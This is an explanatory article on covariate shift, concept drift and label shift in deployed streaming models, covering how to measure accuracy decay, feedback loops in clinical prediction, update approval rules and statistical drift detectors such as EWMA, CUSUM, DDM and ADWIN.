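# Covariate shift and concept drift in deployed sequential learners: detection, adaptation and the limits of personalised models

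## Covariate shift, concept drift and models that learn over time

Covariate shift and concept drift are two ways that the data a predictive model receives in use can differ from its training data. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so some kinds of case appear more often than they did in training and others less often. Under concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, so the same input now requires a different prediction. Both can lower a model's accuracy, but they require different repairs. The problem arises wherever a model stays in use for a long time, such as in fraud detection, chemical plant control, or a wristband that uses heart rate to detect whether its wearer is asleep.

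### Streams, deployed models and personal models

A stream is a sequence of data that a model must predict as they arrive in time order. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, write it as (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, where x is the input at each moment and y is the correct answer, or label. For the wristband, x might be the average heart rate over one minute and y the wearer's true state, asleep or awake.

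A deployed sequential learner is a model that runs on a stream of data and that its operator updates, or could update, as new data arrive. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes its cycle in three steps. First, the model predicts a label for a new input. When the true label arrives some time later, the system computes the prediction's error. It then either uses the labelled example to update the model or leaves the model unchanged. Streaming algorithms use limited memory and usually process each example only once, because the stream may never end.

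Many deployed models are population models, fitted to data from many people, while a personal model is fitted or adapted to one person. The case for personal models is that bodies differ. *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Cecotti, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviews devices that read commands from the brain's electrical activity. It attributes differences between users to factors such as skull thickness and the folding of the cortex, and also describes changes from day to day and within a single session, through fatigue or a shifted electrode. A personal model avoids the differences between people but not the changes within one person, and it has little data to learn from. A week of heart-rate readings, taken once a minute, contains 10,080 numbers but only seven examples of a night.

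### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for the input and Y for the label. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. Suppose the wearer of the wristband sleeps eight hours a day, or 480 minutes out of 1,440. Heart rate is below 60 beats per minute in 90% of the sleeping minutes and 15% of the waking ones. That makes 432 sleeping and 144 waking minutes below 60, so the probability of sleep given a low reading is 75%. If the wristband can only distinguish low readings from high ones, its best rule is to report sleep below 60 and waking otherwise. This rule is right for 1,248 of the 1,440 minutes, or 86.7%.

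Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose new firmware saves power by skipping, at random, half of the minutes in which heart rate is 60 or above. Readings below 60 now make up 57.1% of the record, up from 40%. A low reading still means sleep with probability 75%, because the firmware selects minutes by heart rate alone. The best rule is unchanged, but its accuracy falls to 83.3% because the high readings, which are easier to classify, are now rarer. Retraining on heart rate alone could not recover the loss.

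Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose the wearer catches a fever and spends the day in bed. The fever raises heart rate from below 60 to 60 or above in 144 sleeping minutes, and rest lowers it from 60 or above to below 60 in 144 waking minutes. The number of low readings (below 60) and the amount of sleep are unchanged, but the probability that a low reading means sleep is now only 50%. Accuracy falls to 66.7%, and counting high and low readings would not reveal the drop.

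Label shift uses the other way of splitting the joint distribution, P(Y) P(X|Y). The label frequencies, P(Y), change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose a new baby cuts the wearer's sleep to four hours. The wearer's heart rate follows the same pattern as before in sleep and in waking, but the probability that a low reading comes from sleep drops to 54.5% because the wearer sleeps less. At three hours it would be 46%, and the best guess for a low reading would change to "awake".

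| Situation | Readings below 60 | Time asleep | Asleep, given below 60 | Asleep, given 60 or above | Accuracy of the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 40.0% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 5.6% | 86.7% |
| Covariate shift (firmware) | 57.1% | 45.2% | 75.0% | 5.6% | 83.3% |
| Concept drift (fever) | 40.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 66.7% |
| Label shift (four hours' sleep) | 27.5% | 16.7% | 54.5% | 2.3% | 85.8% |

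By Bayes' rule, then, label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) illustrate this with pneumonia in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. A cough is normally weak evidence of the disease, but in an epidemic it is much stronger evidence, even though the disease produces the same symptoms. They also argue that the covariate shift assumption suits predicting an effect from its causes, while the label shift assumption suits predicting a cause from its effects. Sleep slows the heart, so a sleep detector that uses heart rate predicts a cause from its effect, and pure covariate shift needs some special reason, such as the firmware.

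Whether an event counts as concept drift also depends on which inputs the model has. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors prescribe more often to severely ill patients. If severe illness becomes more common but severity isn't recorded, the observed relation between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment works as before. Similarly, if the wristband also measured temperature, the probability of sleep given both heart rate and temperature might stay the same throughout the illness. The fever would then be a covariate shift towards feverish readings.

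### How accuracy falls when the correct rule has not moved

In the firmware example, the model already had the best rule, and covariate shift reduced its performance only slightly. The reduction can be much larger when the model is too simple to express the correct rule, or when its training data covered only part of the input range.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y|X). Suppose readings below 40 occur only when the wearer is awake with a loose strap, readings from 40 to 60 occur only during sleep, and readings above 60 occur only during waking. The correct rule needs two thresholds, but the model has only one. If 2% of readings fall below 40, 33% between 40 and 60, and 65% above 60, the model can report sleep for everything up to 60 and be right 98% of the time. Then the strap wears out and the shares become 30%, 20% and 50%. The same threshold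 is now right only 70% of the time, while always reporting waking would be right 80% of the time. The change in P(X) has changed which rule is best for a one-threshold model, even though P(Y|X) is the same.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift and worked out how to correct for it. When the model is misspecified and the sample is large, the best weight for each training example is the importance weight, the ratio of its input's density now to its density in training. In the example, each loose-strap reading in the old data would count 15 times, and each reading between 40 and 60 would count about 0.6 times.

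With a sufficiently flexible model, weighting is unnecessary in principle because ordinary fitting still converges on the truth. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) accept this in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, but argue that very complex models have huge variance. In practice, one has to settle for a model that is complex enough but not too complex.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, later made the favourable case precise. They studied maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. For a broad class of well-specified models they proved that plain maximum likelihood on the old data, with no weights, is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Its excess loss on the new data is, apart from a logarithmic term, of the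 order of

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of training examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the old and new inputs, which measure how precisely the parameters can be estimated from each set of inputs. With no shift, the trace Tr equals the number of parameters. It grows when predictions on the new inputs depend on parameters that the old inputs gave little information about. For a straight line through the origin with constant noise, the trace is the mean square of the new inputs divided by that of the old, so inputs three times as large make the excess loss nine times as large.

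A locally trained model can fail in this way even when its form is correct. If a personal model is trained only on data from quiet days, those data provide weak evidence about days of hard exercise, and the sample is small.

### Abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring change

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines the width of a drift as the distance between its start and end points in the stream. An abrupt change has a width of zero. Gama and colleagues give the example of a replacement sensor with a different calibration. In an incremental change, the distribution passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out or regular training lowers the resting pulse. In a gradual change, the old and new distributions alternate, and the new one becomes more frequent. For example, a wearer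 who is moving to night work might do one night shift in the first week and five in the sixth. A recurring change brings back an earlier state, as when a wearer gets hay fever every spring.

Not every change in the data is drift. Gama and colleagues exclude outliers, which are single random deviations that a model should not adapt to. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) also excludes changes that follow a known pattern, such as warmer weather every summer, and treats them as part of the concept.

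Whether a change is abrupt or incremental for a deployed model depends on how long the change takes relative to the time between updates. A fever that develops over six hours is incremental for a model that updates every ten minutes, but abrupt for one that updates once a day, because the change is complete before the model has learned from any intermediate data. In *An unsupervised transfer learning algorithm for sleep monitoring*, She, Zhai and colleagues (2019) describe a method that retrains on its own predicted labels. They warn that an infection that suddenly raises the sleeping heart rate could make the previous day's classifier miss a sleep session.

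### True labels, delayed labels and no labels

As in the fever example, concept drift can leave the inputs looking the same, so that only labels reveal it. True labels come from a source independent of the model. For sleep, the standard source is polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain, heart and muscle signals that a technician scores in a clinic. She and colleagues call it too expensive and cumbersome for monitoring outside the laboratory. Sleep diaries are cheaper but less reliable.

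Labels may also come late. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines verification latency as the time between an input's arrival and its label's arrival, which is infinite if the label never comes. It sorts streams by whether labels come at once or late, and for all examples or only some. Researchers have least explored streams where labels are both late and partial, though these are common. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out that a bank may wait weeks to confirm a fraud, and that a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepted them. In the lender's case, the model's decisions determine which labels exist, so the labelled examples are a biased sample.

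A late label can be correct and still mislead, because it reflects the concept that held when the input arrived. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the delay with the width of the drift. For a drift spread over 10,000 examples, it classes a delay of 2,500 as safe. At a delay of 10,000, the labels reflect a mixture of old and new concepts, and at 20,000, each label reflects a concept that no longer holds when the label arrives.

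Some data streams have labels only at the start, such as those from a wristband whose wearer spent the first night in a sleep clinic. Gomes and colleagues note that nobody can then verify the model's accuracy with confidence while it runs. The system may update the model using pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used in place of true labels, but these provide no independent evidence that the update was right.

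### Loose usage

Papers define these terms differently. Gama and colleagues define concept drift as any change in the joint distribution, which includes covariate shift and label shift, and Barboza and colleagues report that most definitions do the same. Papers that use this broad definition call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. *Learning from Data Streams* instead defines real drift in terms of P(X|Y). *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "population drift" among the names for a change in P(Y|X), whereas *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), lists it as an equivalent of covariate shift. The 2012 paper also quotes one published definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays the same.

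This loose use of "covariate shift" has practical consequences in work on physiological signals. Cecotti et al. define the term strictly, but then illustrate it with a mental task that evokes different brain signals on different days. She et al. let the distribution of signals given sleep or waking change over time, and describe their classifier as adjusting for covariate shift. In both cases P(X|Y) changes, which usually changes P(Y|X) too.

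For example, suppose heart rate is normally distributed with a mean of 55 in sleep and 75 in waking, a standard deviation of 10 in each, and the two states are equally common. The log-odds of sleep at heart rate x are then −0.2(x − 65), so the best threshold is 65, and a reading of 70 means sleep with probability 27%. If an infection raises both means by 10, the log-odds become −0.2(x − 75), and the same reading means sleep with probability 73%. A model that keeps the old threshold now detects 50% of sleeping minutes, down from 84%. P(Y|X) would stay the same only if waking minutes became about 7.4 times as common as sleeping ones at the same moment, which is unlikely.

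By the strict definitions, the infection is concept drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would classify it the same way, because they count a change in P(X|Y) as concept shift when the class causes the signal. The distinction matters because importance weights correct only for a change in P(X). Weighting the old examples would not change their labels, and here the old labels around 70 are mostly wrong.

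### The order of work

To keep a model accurate on a stream, the operator first scores its predictions against true labels as these arrive. The operator then looks for changes, largely with drift detectors, which are statistical procedures that raise an alarm when errors or inputs change by more than chance would explain. An alarm does not identify what changed, so the operator has to diagnose it. Gama and colleagues observe that only changes that affect the prediction decision require adaptation, and the firmware example would require none. If the change does harm, the operator chooses an update to suit it, then checks the updated model against the old one, on true labels if there are any, before relying on it. If an update makes matters worse, the operator may have to reset the model, returning its parameters to an earlier trusted state. This is possible only if the operator saved such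 a state before the update began.

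## Measuring how much accuracy is lost over time

Decay is the accuracy a deployed model loses as incoming data diverge from its training data. To measure it, an operator needs true labels from after the training period. The operator also needs a second model for comparison, because accuracy can also fall when the cases become harder.

### Testing in time order

Developers usually test a model by splitting the labelled data at random, training on one part and scoring the model on the rest. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) explain in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that this works if all the examples are independent draws from one distribution and later inputs will come from that distribution too. On a drifting stream, later inputs come from a different distribution, and a random split can completely hide the loss of accuracy.

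Suppose the wearer of the wristband slowly loses fitness, so that their sleeping heart rate rises. The share of readings between 60 and 70 recorded during sleep, rather than when awake, rises from 10% in month 1 to 30%, 50%, 70% and then 90% in month 5. Each month has the same number of these readings. At the end of month 4, a developer wants to know how well a model will classify them in month 5.

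| Test | Training data | Asleep in training data | Model's answer | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Half of months 1–4 | 40% | Awake | Other half of months 1–4 | 60% |
| Time-ordered split | Months 1–3 | 30% | Awake | Month 4 | 30% |
| Actual use | Months 1–4 | 40% | Awake | Month 5 | 10% |

The model learns the same rule each time, so the accuracy estimates differ only because the test data differ. The time-ordered split, which trains on earlier data and tests on later data, gives an estimate much closer to the true accuracy. It still overestimates accuracy here because the drift continues after the test.

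Random splits also overstate accuracy on personal data because neighbouring minutes are alike. If 2:14 a.m. is in the training set and 2:15 a.m. is in the test set, the model is tested on data almost identical to its training data. The developer should therefore hold out whole nights. Any constants used to prepare the data, such as the wearer's average heart rate, should also come from the training period alone.

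A single split tests the model on only one later period. On a stream, an operator can test on every labelled example by scoring the model's prediction before training the model on it, which is called prequential or test-then-train evaluation. The average should cover only recent predictions, because older ones can hide a drop in accuracy. A model that is right on 90% of its first 9,000 predictions and 50% of the next 1,000 still has an overall accuracy of 86%. When labels come late, the operator should score the prediction the model made at the time, since a newer version may have learned from later data.

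Test scores go out of date even when the model doesn't change. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open language models on 12 datasets with dated examples, and tried to predict each model's score in the next period. Predicting from the latest year's score alone, instead of the average of all earlier years, cut the mean error by about a third. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth.

### Plotting error against age

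In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) defined a model's age as the time since it last trained on then-current data. They took 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and applied four standard types of model to each. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it at a random later date. They then plotted the relative error against age:

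E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ is the deployment date and dT is the model's age. A value of 2 means the error has doubled. Models degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. In some cases the median error stayed steady while the gap between the best and worst quarters of the deployments widened, so a plot of the median alone would not have shown the problem.

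The expected error of a fixed model can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes, so Vela and colleagues went too far in concluding that drift could trigger this degradation but not fully explain it. They had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target variable, but the remaining datasets could still have had slow drift or changes in the inputs. They also based their conclusion on one type of model failing after a year on data where another stayed accurate, which shows that the same drift can harm one model without harming another.

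In *Drift Happens*, a more recent comparison of newer types of model, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained each model on all data up to one period, tested it on every period, and recorded the scores in a matrix. They defined decay as the average score on the last training period minus the average score on later periods. All 21 image models lost accuracy, by 7.1 to 13.9 percentage points, when classifying the sex of students in 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013. All 19 text models became worse at predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews. Most of the 20 models that sorted scientific papers by subject lost only about three points of AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

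The model that loses the least accuracy over time may not be the best one to deploy. In the portrait task, a small network that did not use the layout of the image lost the least, 7.1 points, but averaged only 62.3% on later years. A large convolutional network, which builds up its features from small patches of the image, lost 13.7 points but still had the highest accuracy of any model on later years, at 79.0%.

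The effect of a model's age can also be confused with differences in the difficulty of the test data. When Holzinger and Colletti trained the large convolutional network on portraits up to 1944, its accuracy was 97.1% on portraits from 1944 and 80.2% on those from later years. When they trained it on portraits up to 1978, its accuracy was 85.9% on portraits from 1978 and 91.4% on later ones. The second result evidently arose because the 1978 portraits were harder to classify than most later ones, not because the network improved with age.

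Averaging over many starting dates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because only the earliest models can be tested at the longest intervals after training. In the portrait study, those models were poor from the start. The ones trained on data up to 1905 scored between 40% and 70% on data from 1905.

A better correction is to compare the old model with a new one on the same test data. Thomas and colleagues did this with language models of 411 million parameters, training a separate one on each year of web text. They defined the excess loss as

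ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

where L(s,t) is the prediction loss in year t of a model trained on year s. If year t is hard for every model, both terms rise and the difficulty largely cancels. In all three collections of web text they studied, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year than when it came before, and a deployed model always faces the former case.

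### The frozen copy

When a model updates itself, its running score mixes the damage from drift with the benefit of the updates. To separate them, the operator keeps a frozen copy, which is the model as first deployed with its parameters fixed, and runs it on the same inputs. If the operator can also train a fresh model on current labels, two subtractions describe the situation:

gain from updating = error of frozen copy − error of updated model

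loss still to recover = error of updated model − error of fresh model

In the fitness example, a model retrained each month on only the latest month's data would switch its answer to "asleep" after month 4 and be right for 90% of the readings in month 5. The frozen copy would be right for 10%, so updating would have gained 80 percentage points. If the gain is negative, the operator would have done better not to update the model.

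Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a model trained once on news from January 2012 with a copy updated every month. The old model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose to about 30% above the updated copy's. They also tested ways of preparing a model for future data without seeing any, by averaging its past parameters or extending their trend. Across tasks that included news summarisation and classifying satellite images, no method consistently beat the latest available model. The latest model is a harder baseline than the original, and the right one for a method meant to improve on ordinary retraining.

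### Decay in one brain-computer interface over five years

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed measurements of decay in a personal model, in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. They analysed 73 sessions from 2016 to 2021 with one participant, T5, a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury. Two 96-electrode implants recorded activity in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. As he attempted to move his hand, a linear decoder converted the firing rates on 192 channels into cursor velocity. For pairs of sessions, they fitted a decoder to one session and tested it on the other. The tasks had known targets, so they used the direction from cursor to target as the true label.

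They measured two kinds of change. A neuron's average firing rate can shift, which makes an old decoder push the cursor constantly in one direction. A neuron's tuning can also change, so that it responds more weakly or to a different direction of movement. Both change the distribution of signals given the intended movement, just as the infection changed the distribution of heart rate given sleep.

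To measure the constant push, they fitted the equation

ŷ = c y + b + ε

Here y is the unit vector from the cursor to the target, ŷ is the decoder's output, c is the strength of the output towards the target, b is the constant push and ε is noise. The normalised bias is ‖b − b₀‖ / c, where b₀ is any bias already present in the true directions. The calculation uses only data from when the cursor was far from the target and T5 was making his greatest effort. A value of 0 means no bias, and a value of 1 means the bias is as strong as that effort.

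Within a session, normalised bias averaged 0.12 on the blocks used for training and 0.24 on the held-out blocks. After one to two weeks, its median was about 0.79, which Wilson and colleagues judged high enough to make control almost impossible. With a bias of that size, if T5 pushed straight up with full effort, a sideways bias would send the cursor 38 degrees off course, and a downward bias would slow it to about a fifth of the intended speed.

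To measure the change in tuning, they compared the weights of two decoders. They treated each decoder's weights as one long vector and took the angle between the two vectors:

cos θ = (D₁ · D₂) / (‖D₁‖ ‖D₂‖)

An angle of 0 degrees means that two decoders read the same pattern of activity, and 90 degrees means that their patterns have nothing in common. The median angle was 41 degrees within a session and 71 degrees after one to two weeks, so the cosine fell from about 0.75 to 0.33. The proper baseline is 41 degrees, because two decoders fitted to different parts of the same session already differ that much, through noise in the fitting and changes during the session.

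The last measure, R-squared, is the share of the variation in the true direction vectors that the decoder predicts. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average, and negative if they are worse. The median R-squared fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

| Measure | Within a session | After one to two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised bias | 0.12 on training blocks, 0.24 on held-out blocks (means) | About 0.79 (median) |
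| Angle between decoders (median) | 41° | 71° |
| R-squared (median) | 0.39 | 0.21 |

Two examples from the same study show why it helps to measure bias and tuning separately. In one, an old decoder had an R-squared of −0.21, and correcting the average firing rates alone raised it to 0.23. In the other, tuning had changed so much that the old decoder still had an R-squared of −0.016 after this correction, while a new decoder reached 0.53.

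These figures come from one person, T5, whose signals Wilson and colleagues say may be unusually unstable. They cite a study in monkeys in which fixed linear decoders performed consistently for hundreds of days, although other work with human users has also found instability.

Performance doesn't always keep getting worse. In a separate month-long test of recalibration by inferred targets, the researchers also ran a fixed decoder, correcting only its averages. With the fixed decoder, T5 took a mean of 6.83 seconds to reach a target on day 14 and 3.61 seconds on day 28, apparently because his brain activity had moved back towards its original pattern. Without this comparison, the researchers could have credited a recalibration method with a recovery it didn't cause.

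### When a model changes its own labels

All these measurements assume that the prediction does not affect the label. But in medicine, a prediction can change a patient's treatment, and therefore the outcome that later becomes the label. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied a model that predicts death in intensive care. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who trust it may give palliative care instead of treatment, so that the patient dies and the prediction is recorded as correct.

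Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will die whatever the doctors do, and the other 900 will survive if treated. The model correctly flags 80 of the 100 as likely to die and wrongly flags 180 of the 900. Its accuracy is 80% and its false positive rate, the share of survivors that it flags, is 20%. Then suppose the doctors withhold treatment from every flagged patient, and all 180 wrongly flagged patients die. The records then contain 280 deaths, 260 of them predicted, and 720 survivors, none of them flagged. The model now appears 98% accurate, with no false positives.

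Retraining then makes the model worse. If the operator resets the threshold so that the model again flags 20% of recorded survivors, it will flag 144 more patients like those 720. It now flags 324 (36%) of every 900 patients whom treatment would save.

Adam and colleagues simulated this loop on the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays. A model updated every year did much better than one trained on 1996–1997 data and never updated when there was no feedback, but did worse when there was. In another experiment, they updated a logistic regression model repeatedly, resetting its threshold each time to keep the false positive rate at 20%. The actual false positive rate on clean test data kept rising, while AUC stayed almost flat. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it did not reflect the increase in the number of patients flagged.

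The researchers acknowledge that this simulation was a worst case, because it assumed that doctors always followed the model and that every false alarm led to a death. The false positive rate usually rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. Among the update methods, retraining on only the past year's data had worked best in earlier research on a change of record system at the same hospital. Under feedback it was among the worst, because it discarded the labels from before the model came into use.

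One warning sign is a sudden rise in the share of positive cases that the model catches. In the example above, this share rises from 80% to 93% even though the model has not improved. To limit the damage, Adam and colleagues tried removing suspect cases before each update. Dropping every new case that the model had predicted as positive worked best, and did almost as well as removing only the false labels. To measure accuracy, the operator needs some labels that the model could not have influenced, such as those from before deployment. But these labels also become outdated, so the operator cannot use them to detect later drift.

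### Small losses that add up

An operator can also lose accuracy by approving updates one at a time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies how a regulator might let manufacturers update medical software without a new review each time. A natural rule is to approve an update if it is not much worse than the current version on any measure and better on at least one. Repeated use of such a rule can lead to what drug researchers call bio-creep, in which each version is nearly as good as the last but the losses accumulate.

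Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity of 80% (the share of sick patients it detects) and a specificity of 80% (the share of healthy patients it clears). The rule allows one measure to fall by up to 5 points if the other improves. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with previous version | Compared with original |
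|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.00% | 80.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% | Pass | Fail |
| 8 | 75.00% | 75.00% | Pass | Fail |
| 16 | 70.00% | 70.00% | Pass | Fail |

When the operator compares each update with the previous version, every update passes, yet after 16 updates the model has lost 10 points on both measures. If the operator instead compares each update with the fixed original, the decline stops at the second update, which fails because it is worse than the original on both measures.

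Feng and colleagues simulated repeated updates to a model, with each update approved by a statistical test on limited data. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 in the original model to 0.715 when each update was tested only against the last approved version, and to 0.779 when each was tested against the original.

However, the original model is a weak standard once the model has improved. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved at first, then alternately worsened and improved. Comparing each update only with the original model, whose sensitivity was 0.697, let the model lose much of its gain, and it ended at 0.749. Requiring each update to pass against every previously approved version gave 0.799. This stricter rule also held sensitivity at 0.778 in the first simulation, so it protected both the starting level and later gains.

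These results assume that the patient population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models change over time, bad updates passed because they happened to look better when tested. Average sensitivity under the strict rule was then 0.687, compared with 0.712 for a model that never changed. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses how to design approval rules that still limit errors when the distribution shifts.

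When a data stream drifts, the operator should score the original model, the approved versions and the proposed update on the same recent data. If the update's score today is lower than the original's score at launch, the cause could be a worse model or a harder month of data. If the correct rule has changed a lot, even a poor update may beat the original, as almost any model would in month 5 of the fitness example. A fresh model trained on current labels then gives a better idea of what accuracy is possible.

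## Detecting that the data have changed

A drift detector works on a sequence of numbers computed from the stream, and the choice of numbers determines whether it needs labels. A detector that tracks inputs, such as heart rate, needs no labels, but one that tracks the model's errors needs the true label for each prediction. If those labels arrive a week late, the alarm will also be a week late. Most classical methods work on either kind of sequence.

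### Moving averages and running sums

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks an average in which the latest observations count most:

z_t = λ x_t + (1 − λ) z_{t−1}

Here x_t is the new observation, z_t is the average, and λ is a smoothing constant between 0 and 1. If the observations are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the average settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)). The chart raises an alarm when z_t is more than L of these standard deviations from the normal mean.

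Suppose the observations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and λ is 0.2. The average then has a standard deviation of one third, so limits of ±1.0 correspond to L = 3. If the mean jumps to 2, the average (ignoring noise) goes to 0.40, 0.72, 0.98 and 1.18, and crosses the limit at the fourth observation. If the mean instead rises by 0.02 with each observation, the average lags the mean by about four observations and crosses the limit at about the 54th, when the mean has reached 1.08.

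A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations from the normal mean μ₀, after subtracting a small allowance k from each:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)

CUSUM raises an alarm when the sum g_t exceeds a threshold h. While the mean is normal, the allowance k keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. After an increase larger than k, the sum grows steadily. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the jump of 2 adds 1.5 per observation, so the sum crosses the threshold at the fourth observation. With the ramp, it crosses at the 47th. A second sum detects decreases in the same way. On independent, normally distributed data, this two-sided CUSUM and the EWMA chart above each give a false alarm roughly once in 500 observations.

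The Page-Hinkley test is a version for when the operator doesn't know the normal mean. It replaces μ₀ with x̄_i, the average of all observations up to the i-th:

m_t = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − δ), summed from i = 1 to t

Here δ is the allowance. The test raises an alarm when m_t rises more than h above its lowest value so far. Both methods go back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Like the EWMA chart, both need labels only if the operator is monitoring errors.

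### Tracking the error rate

Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, applied the EWMA chart to a model's mistakes. Each observation is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The method compares the moving average Z_t with p̂_t, the plain average of all errors so far, which changes more slowly. Once the chart has run for a while, it raises an alarm when

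Z_t > p̂_t + L √( p̂_t (1 − p̂_t) λ/(2 − λ) )

The rule flags only a rising error rate, since a falling one needs no repair. Each update takes the same small amount of computation however long the stream has run. The method works with any classifier, but it needs labels.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and others introduced in 2004, also needs labels. It tracks the overall error rate p_t and its standard error s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t), and remembers the values p_min and s_min from when their sum was lowest. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the two alarm levels that DDM shares with a later variant, RDDM:

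warning: p_t + s_t ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

drift: p_t + s_t ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

The system starts storing examples when the error reaches the warning level, so it already has some recent data to retrain on if the error reaches the drift level.

DDM averages over all predictions since its last reset, so it detects a change more slowly the longer the stream has been stable. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% over 1,000 predictions, and the rate then doubles to 20%. DDM reaches the drift level after about 240 more predictions. After a stable period of 10,000 predictions, it would take about 640. RDDM limits this problem by discarding old predictions.

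### Comparing old data with new

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which chooses its own window length. It keeps a window of recent numbers and tests different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it drops the older part. For numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold is

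ε = √( (1/2m) ln(4n/δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n is the length of the window, n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of its parts, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ = 0.002 and a window covering 1,000 predictions split in the middle, the error rates of the two halves must differ by 17 percentage points for ADWIN to raise an alarm. With 10,000 predictions, they must differ by only 6 points. The window grows while the data are stable, so ADWIN can detect smaller changes after a long quiet period. After an alarm, the operator can retrain on the recent examples in the remaining window.

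Bifet and Gavaldà proved bounds on the probability of both false alarms and missed changes. If the mean stays constant, the probability that ADWIN wrongly shortens the window is at most δ at each step. At one reading a minute, a δ of 0.002 would allow almost three false alarms a day, although the actual rate is usually much lower. ADWIN needs labels to track errors, but it can also track an input without them if the input is scaled to between 0 and 1.

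A single average can miss a change in how several inputs relate to one another. The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) instead marks each input in a window as "old" or "new", trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and measures the classifier's AUC on held-out inputs. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the groups, and D3 raises an alarm when the AUC reaches a chosen threshold. D3 never uses true labels. Khan and Sadaoui note that it detects only linear patterns of drift in the inputs, and that its performance depends heavily on the choice of classifier.

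Such a detector can miss harmful changes, as the wristband examples show. The infection that raised heart rate by 10 beats per minute in both sleep and waking gives an AUC of at most 0.69. The fever that lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points gives 0.50, because the shares of high and low readings stayed the same. The new firmware, which lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, gives 0.59. A change in the inputs is therefore a poor guide to harm, so the operator has to assess harm separately.

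In practice, label-free detectors are often the only option. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten of them and tests seven on 11 real data streams, leaving out three that were too slow or depended on chance. It recommends three detectors, including D3, and the best choice depends on which measure of performance matters most.

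### From tolerable false alarms to a threshold

An alarm means little unless the operator knows how often the detector raises false ones. Ross and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that raises five alarms in 500 observations. All five could be false if it normally gives a false alarm every 100 observations, but the changes are probably real if it gives one only every 5,000.

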